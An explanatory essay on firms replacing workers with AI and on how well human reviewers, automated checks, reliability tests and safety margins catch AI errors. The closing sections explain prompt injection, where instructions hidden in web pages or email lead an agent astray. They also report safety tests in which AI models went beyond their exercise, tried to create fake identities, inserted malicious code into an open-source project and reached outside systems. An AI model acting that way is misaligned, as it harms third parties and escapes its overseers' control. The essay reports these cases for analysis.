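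The Post's AI podcasts introduced errors when summarising articles that reporters and editors had already checked. The Post could argue that a flawed personal podcast is better than none, and that without AI there would be none, but a listener could read the articles or have software read them aloud. The errors harm the listener and anyone misquoted first, and later the Post if people stop trusting it.

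### Klarna's advertising pictures

Klarna's move to AI-generated marketing images caused much less fuss than its AI customer service assistant. In a May 2024 press release, the company said that using image generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E had cut its image production costs by $6 million and reduced the time to make an image from six weeks to seven days. Its marketing chief, David Sandström, said images made specially for occasions such as Mother's Day used to be too expensive.

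Part of the benefit to Klarna came from AI-generated pictures that it would not otherwise have commissioned. The rest came from using AI instead of stock images and paid production, so photographers, illustrators and agencies lost that work.

Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, told Sequoia Capital that in advertising he was "much less impressed" by AI's text than by its pictures, because language models are trained towards the average and "creativity is not the average". By his account, Klarna was not simply using AI wherever it was cheaper.

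The press release doesn't compare how well AI and human pictures sell. But accepting weaker work is fairly safe in advertising pictures, because their faults are easy to see and a dull picture harms nobody outside the company. Klarna's later regrets concerned customer service and cost-cutting in general, and Siemiatkowski didn't single out the pictures when he said in September 2025 that the company had gone too far.

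### Ford's engineers

Ford had automated more of its quality checks and let experienced engineers go. In June 2026, it put 350 veteran engineers, some of them former employees, back on quality work, according to *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026). Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality car.

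A carmaker is more likely to discover this kind of mistake than a company that publishes translations it cannot read. Many defects in Ford's cars lead to warranty repairs and recalls, which the company has to pay for and can count.

That month Ford also came first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality by the research firm J.D. Power. The owners surveyed were judging cars that Ford had already built, so if the engineers returned only in June, they did not contribute to the result.

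### How common reversals are

Gartner, Robert Half and Orgvue have surveyed managers about cutting staff because of AI and rehiring them later. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports Gartner's latest figures, *The AI boomerang effect* (TechSpot, 2026) covers Robert Half's survey, and Illingworth cites Orgvue's. All three companies sell something that managers are more likely to buy if replacing staff with AI is difficult.

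| Survey | Who answered | Result | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, November 2026 | 275 customer service leaders | 21% had cut agents because of AI; 7% had rehired after earlier cuts | Research and advice for managers |
| Robert Half, 2026 | 2,000 hiring managers | 29% had rehired for roles they had cut | Recruitment services |
| Orgvue, April 2025 | Business leaders | 39% had made people redundant because of AI; 55% of those admitted wrong decisions | Workforce planning software |

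Gartner's survey is the most relevant to customer service, and it suggests that large cuts are rare. Leaders who had cut agents because of AI cut 16.7% of their workforce on average over 18 months. If all the organisations surveyed were the same size, this would amount to about 3.5% of all their agents. An earlier Gartner survey, in October 2025, found that 20% of service leaders had reduced headcount, so the share of leaders who had made cuts barely changed in a year.

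The share of cuts that failed is harder to estimate. If every organisation that rehired had cut agents because of AI, a third of the organisations that made such cuts had already rehired. Another 11% of leaders planned to rehire within 18 months, which could raise the share well above half. But the question about rehiring apparently covered any earlier reductions, and 7% of 275 is only about 19 people. The figures also don't distinguish companies that rehired one agent from those that rehired a whole team.

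Gartner predicts that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. Its analyst Kathy Ross told Gibson that the new figures were early support for this prediction. Forrester has made a similar prediction about AI layoffs in general. Both firms sell forecasts, so they have some interest in being right.

Robert Half's rate is probably higher partly because its survey covered many kinds of work, and a manager could say yes after refilling a single role. The managers' reasons are more informative than the rate. About 40% said AI could not replace institutional knowledge, and 38% had underestimated how much human quality control they would need, which corresponds to the cost of checking in the adoption formula.

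Orgvue's 55% applies only to companies that had made people redundant, and is equivalent to about 21% of all the leaders surveyed. Admitting that some decisions were wrong is also different from regretting the use of AI, since a manager might have dismissed the wrong people or dismissed them too early.

Surveys of layoffs miss the most common ways of shrinking a team. In Gartner's survey, 45% of service leaders reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving agents to other parts of the business, while only 20% were using forced cuts. A company that doesn't replace people who leave has no layoff to reverse. If it ends up with too few skilled agents and hires more, it will probably describe this as ordinary recruitment.

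Competition seems to push managers to adopt AI before they know what it is worth. Ivanova describes a survey of 2,000 chief executives by IBM, which sells AI systems and consulting. In the survey, 64% said that the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits. Only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the expected return, though some of the others may still have made money.

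### Why famous cases are a poor guide

Newspapers report big successes and embarrassing failures, and few companies announce that a chatbot is slightly worse than the human agents it replaced but saves enough money to keep. Suppose 1,000 companies replace some of their agents with AI and 100 regret it. If the news covers 20 of those regrets and 20 successes, a reader would think half the projects failed, when the true figure is 10%. The same coverage would give the reader the same impression if 500 companies had regretted it.

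Stories about reversals also become exaggerated as people repeat them. By August 2025, Information Age was citing Klarna as a company that had rehired some of its customer service staff after replacing them with chatbots, although Klarna had started with two freelancers and kept expanding the chatbot's work. Illingworth counts IBM as one of three reversals because it planned to triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026. But that hiring doesn't reverse IBM's use of AI in human resources, where its system still answers 94% of employees' questions without involving a person.

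Memorable mistakes also distort how people judge AI's accuracy. McDonald's tried AI at its drive-throughs for three years, and one customer got an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. The story is funny enough for people to repeat for years, but one mistake doesn't show how often the system got orders wrong, or how often tired employees do.

Success stories are misleading because companies tend to tell them early. Klarna published its results after one month, which would have been too soon to detect effects like the later missed payments in the Chinese debt collection study. Companies that announce savings may also be trying to impress investors or become a favoured customer of an AI supplier. Siemiatkowski said he had wanted OpenAI to use Klarna as a "guinea pig".

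Deployments that drew little publicity are harder to find, but some have lasted a long time. In the early 2000s, Microsoft tested unedited machine translations of its online support articles with Spanish-speaking customers. Microsoft researcher Stephen Richardson reported in 2004 that the company had made the Spanish service permanent and added a Japanese one. Microsoft still publishes machine-translated support pages more than 20 years later.

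Those early translations were much worse than a professional's, and Microsoft had an interest in showing off its own translation software. But most of the articles would otherwise have stayed in English. Microsoft had never paid anyone to translate them, so it had no translators to rehire. A reader with a broken printer could also often find out within minutes whether the advice worked.

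## Studies of people checking AI output

When customers can't easily test the AI's work for themselves, as Microsoft's readers could, firms often promise that a person will review it. How much the promise is worth depends on how many errors the reviewers catch:

residual error rate = AI error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

If 6% of AI drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch two-thirds of them, 2% of finished documents contain one. If the AI improves so that only 3% of drafts contain a serious error, but reviewers relax and catch only a third, the error rate in finished documents is still 2% and customers are no safer.

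Post-editing is also worse value than it used to be. At $59 per document, it used to remove four errors per hundred documents, so it was worthwhile if an error cost the firm more than $1,475. It now removes one error per hundred, so an error has to cost more than $5,900 for post-editing to be worthwhile.

The formula leaves out errors that reviewers introduce into correct drafts. If they do this to 1% of the correct drafts, the residual error rate in this example rises from 2% to almost 3%.

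### Whether better AI makes reviewers careless

In the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants were good enough at maths to interview. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had also tested their maths, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters worked alone or with one of three AI systems, assigned at random, and knew roughly how accurate their system was. The main results cover the last 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

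| Help from AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75% | 30 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the better AI spent about a third less time on each application than those with the weaker one, and followed its advice more often. Their accuracy was one percentage point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, they scored about 0.2 points lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06).

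Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which people make an effort only when the AI's advice leaves them in enough doubt. If the AI is useless, they check everything. As it improves, they trust it more often, sometimes when it is wrong. Dell'Acqua assumes that anyone who makes the effort gets the right answer, but the recruiters who worked alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

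Collins (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Human-AI collaboration*. Recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it, but they did worse by using their own judgement. They must have overruled correct advice on at least a tenth of applications. Even recruiters whose AI was always right, and who knew it was almost always right, ignored it about 15% of the time.

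Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two imperfect systems differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. One system was described as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the other as performing "well" and making "some". The wording may have affected how recruiters behaved. Collins doubts the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

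A larger experiment supports both halves of that guess. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid 1,501 people to judge whether 30 statements each were true. Participants saw the probability that each statement was true, as estimated by the language model GPT-4o. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model rated it certain to be true than when it rated it 50% likely. But spending less effort did little harm to their accuracy. The bigger problem was that they trusted their own judgement too much and gave the AI's confident answers too little weight.

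In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tried different ways of dividing the work.

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | 74.7% |
| The same, but people also saw the AI's estimate | 74.9% |

People improved the AI's results only on statements where its confidence was low, perhaps because they could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't. The researchers estimate that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best division of work between people and AI would be barely better than AI alone.

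A firm can copy this arrangement only if its AI is usually right when it is confident. Agarwal and colleagues ensured this by adjusting GPT-4o's estimates using thousands of statements with known answers. A translation company would need a similar set of checked translations. It couldn't rely on fluent wording instead, because a fluent translation can be wrong, as when a system translated "increased sclerosis" as "multiple sclerosis".

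*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks that resembles the invented example, in which a better AI leaves the final result unchanged. More powerful models produced better work on their own, but people using them produced work of about the same quality whichever model they had. These people may have spoiled good drafts, as the recruiters spoiled good advice, so the result doesn't show that they had stopped checking.

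Studies provide fairly good evidence that people spend less time checking an AI they trust, but only weak evidence that a better AI makes the finished work worse.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount signs that it is wrong. It can lead people to accept a wrong answer or overlook a problem the system didn't flag.

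In an experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was only 5 points and could have been due to chance. A firm that sends doubtful cases to a person may therefore get less help if it shows that person the AI's answer.

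Other studies find that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) asked members of the public and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify aeroplanes with help from a decision aid. About 4% of the cadets and 9% of the public followed wrong advice, and rejecting correct advice was more common in both groups. The experiment didn't test whether people miss problems that the aid doesn't flag, which is the greater danger for someone reading a fluent translation.

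The results depend partly on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all used experts doing tasks like those in their jobs. Many of the other nine used online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. This is more encouraging for firms that employ experienced post-editors than for firms that replace them with the cheapest workers available.

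A common measure of automation bias also works badly for post-editing. The measure, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes it, counts the cases in which someone changes a correct judgement after seeing the system's wrong one. Post-editors usually see the machine's sentence before forming their own view, so there is no earlier judgement to compare.

### When errors are rare

Reviewers may also miss errors because they seldom see any. Psychologists study this by asking people to search for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In an experiment cited by *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

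Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more inclined to answer that nothing was there, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. That is a very large shift, although small studies with striking results may have inflated it. People's ability to tell a target from a harmless object didn't clearly change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners shifted about as much as novices.

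Inattention plays a part too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

Serious errors in translations are rarer than the targets in most of these experiments. If 6% of manuals contain one serious error and each manual has 300 sentences, a reviewer will read about 5,000 sentences for every serious error.

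But the effect is too small to cancel the benefit of better AI. In the classic experiment, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold while the number of targets fell by a factor of fifty, so people missed a target in 3.5% of all images when targets were common and in 0.3% when they were rare. The invented example is therefore pessimistic in assuming that the share of errors caught falls from two-thirds to one-third just because the AI's error rate has halved. Such a fall is more plausible if management also cuts review time because the AI has improved.

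### Post-editing and editing

Correcting a machine translation is usually faster than translating from scratch. In 2018, Antonio Toral, Martijn Wieling and Andy Way had six professional translators work on a chapter of a fantasy novel. The translators produced 18% more per hour when correcting drafts from an older statistical system than when translating from scratch, and 36% more when correcting drafts from a neural system.

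A 36% increase in speed would justify paying about 26% less per word. Agencies have cut some rates by half or more, so the post-editors working at those rates must be using much better systems, earning less per hour or checking less.

Better AI has probably increased the time saved. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as the consulting experiment, had 300 professional translators do short tasks with one of thirteen language models or without AI. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators finished 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The least skilled translators gained the most. Better AI improved the finished translations, which counts against the idea that reviewers always relax enough to cancel the gain.

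These are averages, however, and a good average grade can hide a few serious errors. Masaru Yamada reported in 2019 that student translators had trouble correcting neural translations because the errors resembled human ones. A post-editor can see that an ungrammatical sentence needs attention but may miss a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

The machine's wording also influences the final text where the machine made no errors. In 2019, Toral found that post-edited translations used simpler and more standard language than translations people had written from scratch, and stayed closer to the structure of the original. This hardly matters in a fork manual, where plain and uniform wording may even help. For a publisher such as Harlequin, it is a loss of quality that can occur even when post-editors catch every error.

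The study closest to editors' work is *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), in which people with relevant expertise edited abstracts for an imaginary scientific conference. When they didn't know who had written the abstracts, they made fewer changes to the AI-written ones, often because those seemed more readable. The difference largely disappeared when they knew the source.

Editors may have made fewer changes to the AI drafts because those drafts needed less work, not because the editors were careless. Reviewers' decisions on the abstracts didn't depend on whether a person or an AI had written the first draft. Telling editors that a text is by AI might make them read it more closely, but it might also just make them dislike it. The same paper describes an experiment on German theses in which people rated identical texts lower when they were labeled as AI-written.

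Neither result shows how many factual errors a copy-editor would catch in an AI draft. To measure that, researchers would have to plant errors in AI and human drafts, such as two contradictory dates 80 pages apart, and compare how many of the errors editors find in each.

### Review capacity

AI can produce more work than even careful reviewers have time to read. Software companies have run into this problem early and keep detailed records of who reviewed what. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before the company adds it to the product.

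*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The number of active developers also grew, so total pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half.

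| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled. The number that received a written comment rose by about two-thirds, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers didn't do less work than before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and doubled the number they approved without comment.

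Review seems to have become less thorough elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests that used AI and to 46% for the rest. The drop in both groups suggests that reviewers were generally short of time, not just more trusting of AI. Not all the evidence points to less scrutiny, though. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI code than for human code.

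Lighter review did no obvious damage at the company that He and colleagues studied. Reverts, which undo changes that cause trouble, made up no larger a share of pull requests than before. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after the company accepted one of their AI-written changes.

This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a revert rate misses many problems. Developers may fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and code that works today may be hard to modify later. Reverts also depend on somebody noticing the problem, so a company that reads less of its code could see fewer reverts even as the code gets worse.

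### Automated checks and when to call a person

Firms can reduce reviewers' workload by having software check the AI's work and send only doubtful cases to people. The software has to catch different errors from the ones people catch. Suppose it removes half of the 6% of drafts with serious errors. If reviewers still catch two-thirds of the rest, 1% of documents remain wrong. If the software has removed the easy errors and reviewers catch only a third of the others, 2% remain wrong, the same as with review alone.

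*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* models a system in which the AI retries any answer that scores below an automatic verifier's pass mark. The paper proves that neither a higher automation rate nor a higher pass mark guarantees better quality.

A higher pass mark can lower quality. Suppose the AI translates 100 manuals. All score at least 80, but four contain serious errors. With a pass mark of 80, the firm releases all 100, and 4% have serious errors. With a pass mark of 90, 50 manuals pass at once, including two with serious errors. The AI rewrites the other 50 until 40 pass, but it has learned only what raises the verifier's score, and four of those 40 have serious errors. The firm now releases 90 manuals, of which six, or 6.7%, have serious errors.

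The paper's solution is to have experts judge a sample of the answers that the system would release under different combinations of pass mark and attempt limit. A statistical test then rejects any combination whose error rate hasn't been shown to be below the firm's maximum, and the firm uses the remaining combination that automates the most work. If none passes, people do all the work.

The method stayed within a 5% error limit on a set of questions about financial reports, where about 1.2% of the answers it released were wrong. As experts judged more answers, the share of questions the system could safely answer by itself rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, which still left about three-quarters to people. Simpler rules that released answers with consistently high verifier scores either exceeded the 5% limit or automated no more than 1.3% of questions.

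Proving that an error rate is low takes many expert judgements. To be 95% confident that a single rule keeps serious errors below 2%, an expert would have to read 149 released manuals and find none. At $60 each, that costs about $9,000. A system with a true error rate of 1% would pass this test less than a quarter of the time. A test with a larger sample could allow a few errors, but halving the gap between the true rate and the limit roughly quadruples the number of judgements the firm needs.

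The result also holds only while the AI, the verifier and the type of work stay the same. If the supplier updates the model or the fork maker starts translating legal contracts, the experts have to start again.

### What reviewers need

Reviewers need enough time to find errors and an easy way to correct them. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that reviewers will let more errors through if approving a document takes one click but correcting it means filling in a form. Paying reviewers by the word has a similar effect, because every correction lowers their hourly earnings. More time isn't always enough, since in some searches for rare targets, people kept missing them even when researchers made them wait before answering.

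Reviewers also need the authority to stop bad work, whether the firm employs them by choice or because the law requires human oversight. The Washington Post's reviewers rejected at least two-thirds of its AI podcast scripts, but the product team still recommended launching the podcast. The workers who took over angry customers' chats on Taobao had the authority to step in but often did so too late. Reviewers should therefore see the work early enough to change the outcome.

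Seeded errors, which a firm plants on purpose, can keep reviewers alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, many or all of which contained the letter, helped the students find the letter more often in the original displays without raising more false alarms. Many countries require a similar system at airports, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

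In later experiments, seeding helped much less with targets that didn't look like the seeded ones. Post-editors who keep finding planted torque errors may therefore get better at checking numbers but no better at spotting a mistranslated part name. Seeding at the same rate would also add a fifth to the cost of review, about $12 per manual, and the firm would have to remove every planted error before publication.

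A firm can also use planted errors to estimate the terms in the residual error formula. Suppose reviewers find 40 of 60 planted errors, or two-thirds, and find real serious errors in 40 of 1,000 manuals. The AI's error rate is then about 6%, and about 2% of the manuals still contain a serious error after review. With only 60 planted errors, the true share caught could be from about 54% to 77%. The estimate will be too optimistic if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

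A firm can avoid that problem by having a second expert recheck a sample of the approved manuals from scratch, preferably without seeing the first reviewer's changes. The sample should include manuals the AI was confident about, because otherwise the firm will never learn whether the AI's confidence is justified.

The help and feedback that work best for reviewers can change as they improve. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters at first did best when they saw evidence without the AI's verdict. By a later round of experiments, the accuracy of raters working alone had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the same help no longer made a clear difference.

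Telling reviewers after every document whether they were right can backfire when errors are rare. Caruso and colleagues found that people who got feedback after each search were even more inclined to say nothing was there, probably because almost every message confirmed that answer. The finding comes from comparing different studies, so other differences between them may be partly responsible. Still, a firm would probably do better to show its post-editors the serious errors they missed than to tell them they were right about each clean manual.

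## Reliability tests, incident records and safety margins

Even a low error rate can be too high for a firm that handles many cases. If a chatbot makes a serious error in 1% of conversations, a company with a million conversations a year has 10,000 serious errors. Reliability also falls when a system has to get many things right in a row. One that succeeds on 90% of independent trials has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). To raise that chance to 90%, it would have to succeed on 98.7% of trials.

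Real failures are rarely independent. Suppose the fork maker's customers make ten kinds of request equally often. Chatbot A fails at random on one in ten requests of every kind. Chatbot B always fails on exchanges and never fails on the other nine kinds. Both succeed 90% of the time, but a firm that notices B's pattern can send exchanges to a person and let B handle everything else without error. It can't do the same with A, whose failures are spread across every kind of request. But if nobody notices B's pattern, customers who want an exchange are worse off with B, because trying again never works.

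Failures can also cluster in time. If the chatbot handles a million conversations a year, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious error, the number of serious errors will almost always be between 9,700 and 10,300 a year. If each costs the firm $50, it can budget for about $500,000. If the chatbot is instead normally flawless but has a 10% chance each year of a faulty update that spoils 100,000 conversations, the expected annual cost is still $500,000. But in any given year the firm loses either nothing or $5 million, which might bankrupt it.

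### Repeated tests of customer service agents

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this kind of consistency for AI agents, which are language models that can use software to act as well as talk. The agent plays a customer service worker for a shop or an airline, and a second language model plays the customer. In an example from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the customer asks the agent to "change my flight to an earlier departure". The agent has to get the information it needs, follow the company's rules and make the right changes to the company's records.

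There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent passes a task if the database ends up exactly as it should and its replies contain all the information the customer asked for. Software checks both, so researchers can run each task many times.

Yao and colleagues' measure of consistency, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task k times out of k. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to pick k successes divided by the number of ways to pick any k trials:

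pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

For example, if an agent succeeds in three of four trials, there are six ways to pick two trials, and three of them contain only successes. The estimate of pass^2 is therefore 50%. Averaging over all the tasks gives the agent's score. (Programmers often use a measure called pass@k, which is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. It rises with more attempts, while pass^k falls.)

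The best agents of 2024, such as those built on GPT-4o, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and their pass^8 in retail was below 25%. Models have improved a lot since then, as the GDPval results showed, so these scores are a poor guide to current agents.

No customer needs the same return processed eight times, so the average score is a better estimate than pass^k of how many customers get what they want. But a firm needs pass^k to know how far it can trust its own tests. If chatbot B handles a refund correctly once, it will do so for the next customer too, whereas chatbot A would still have a one in ten chance of getting the next refund wrong.

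Later tests make the conversations harder. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ²-bench adds a telecoms company where the customer also has to carry out steps, as in real technical support. *CAST* (2026) uses τ-trait, which varies the customers' personalities and adds telecoms and remote healthcare. *T1-Bench* (2026) covers more kinds of service and requires the agent to search, book, modify and cancel during a conversation while keeping track of earlier results.

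All these tests rely on simulated customers, which *Lost in Simulation* finds are unreliable stand-ins for people. Each of the original τ-bench tasks also has a single correct outcome, so they leave out disputes where a good agent would use judgement, such as whether to offer a loyal customer a partial refund. The set of 50 airline tasks is also small. An agent that would handle 90% of all such requests could easily score anywhere from 82% to 98% on a random 50, and repeating the same 50 tasks doesn't remove this uncertainty.

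### Reliability apart from capability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* divides reliability into four parts and measures each separately from average success. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same four parts. The examples below apply them to the fork maker's chatbot.

| Part of reliability | What researchers measure | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task go the same way | It approves a refund on Monday and refuses the same one on Tuesday |
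| Robustness | Whether small changes, such as rewording or a broken tool, affect the result | It understands "return" but not "send back" |
| Predictability | Whether the system is right when it is confident | It gives a wrong torque without any sign of doubt |
| Safety | How often the system breaks a rule, and how much harm results | It reveals one customer's address to another |

A more capable model can perform better on average without improving on all four aspects of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly. A firm that replaces its chatbot with a higher-scoring model therefore can't assume the new one is more predictable.

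Safety is the hardest part to test, because most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Suppose 999 failures out of 1,000 cost the firm $5 each and one costs $100,000. The average failure then costs about $105. But if the firm's trial contains 100 failures, there is a 90% chance that none of them is the expensive kind, in which case the firm will conclude that the average failure costs $5.

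*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* also recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task, not just the result. An agent could look through other customers' records before processing a return correctly, and the final database would show nothing wrong. For agents that act on outside systems, the paper also recommends testing whether the firm can recover from a mistake and keep the agent under control.

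### Safety margins

Engineers deal with rare but serious failures by keeping a safety margin, the gap between expected performance and the point where failure becomes unacceptable. A lifting strap that breaks at five tonnes might be rated for one tonne, a safety factor of five. The margin allows for things the engineer doesn't know, such as how worn the strap is or whether someone has mislabelled the load. It should be larger if the breaking point is uncertain or people will be standing underneath.

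The cost-adjusted bar includes no safety margin. A firm exactly at the bar only breaks even, so it loses money if the AI makes slightly more errors than expected or if each error costs slightly more. In the invented translation example, raw output stops being the cheapest choice when each serious error costs the company $1,475. A company that loses $500 per serious error therefore has a safety factor of about three. The calculation leaves out readers' losses, so this margin doesn't protect them.

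A firm could set a margin for its chatbot in the same way. A firm that can tolerate serious errors in 1% of conversations might deploy the chatbot only if it expects a rate below 0.2%. The margin makes testing more expensive. The firm would need about 1,500 independent test conversations with no serious errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.2%, compared with about 300 for a limit of 1%.

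### How cost pressure uses up the margin

A safety margin that exists at launch may not last. The Danish safety researcher Rasmussen gave an influential account of why in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured work as taking place within three boundaries. The company fails economically beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and accidents can happen beyond the third, which is the boundary of acceptable performance.

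People constantly try small variations in how they work. Management pushes them away from economic failure, and they prefer methods that take less effort. Both pressures tend to make work drift towards the third boundary, even though nobody has decided to take more risk.

Backup protections can hide the drift, because weakening one of several defences has no immediate effect and people may not notice it. Each department's safety then depends on defences that other departments may also be weakening. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Time pressure, excess passengers and cargo, and a docking procedure changed for an unfamiliar port each came from decisions in a different part of the system. Rasmussen argued that the same commercial pressure is behind all the failures in such accidents, so they are not independent.

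A weakness of this account is that it relies on accident investigations. Investigators seldom study companies that cut costs for years without an accident, so it's unclear how often such cost-cutting leads to disaster. Some cuts also remove only excess safety margin.

Rasmussen doubted that wider margins would solve the problem, because people adapt to them and use them up. Safety campaigns counteract this only while they last. Rasmussen thought the most promising approach was to find the boundary of safe operation, show it to the people doing the work and let them practise near it. Working close to a known boundary may be safer than relying on a large margin that erodes unpredictably.

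The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people stop noticing that they have moved away from their original standards. She studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after rubber O-ring seals failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had known about problems with the seals since the 1970s. After each sign of danger they reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk and flew again, and they judged the next problem against what they had accepted last time. According to the definition in Schneier's *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, outsiders can see that the behaviour is deviant, but the people inside have got used to it.

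A firm could do the same with AI updates. Suppose a manager approves each new version if its serious error rate is no more than 10% higher than the previous version's. After eight updates, an error rate of 1% could have risen to 2.1%, an increase the manager might never have approved in one step. Holding every version to the original limit would prevent this.

### Whether deployed AI shows this drift

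Drift happens when practice gradually departs from a standard, usually because earlier departures did no visible damage. A firm that has worked out the consequences of lower quality and openly chosen to accept it isn't drifting. To show drift, a researcher would need records of the same firm's checks and errors over several years.

The software company that He and colleagues studied is the closest example, because people there reviewed a shrinking share of code changes and nothing obvious went wrong. A defence weakening as Rasmussen describes would look like this, but so would the removal of an unnecessary check. The company had also added AI reviews, which may have made up for some of the lost human ones. The Washington Post's podcasts are a weaker example, because the newspaper ignored its own standard from the start instead of relaxing it over time.

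Prompt injection may fit Vaughan's account better. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an AI agent that reads the text may follow them. Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* discusses an essay in which Johann Rehberger argues that organisations are getting used to this risk. In December 2025, Willison could not point to any headline-grabbing case of real economic harm, and wondered whether anyone would care without one. The lack of a disaster is some evidence that the risk is small, but firms could easily give it too much weight, as NASA did after each successful flight.

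The most detailed incident records come from safety tests of the most capable AI models, not from ordinary deployments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, which was standard in such tests at the time. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts to create fake identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others came from Mythos 5.

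Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained access to outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It didn't identify the fourth, which happened in January, until August because the first search had missed a set of transcripts.

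Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, but this average would be a poor predictor of the rate in the next test. All four incidents came from tests built by the same partner and had a common cause. In AISI's test, under different conditions, the rate was about one in five.

The January case shows that a defence can fail for months without anyone noticing, as Rasmussen warned, but the cause was a misconfiguration rather than a gradual relaxation of standards. The responses also suggest that this was not normalisation. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default, and Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

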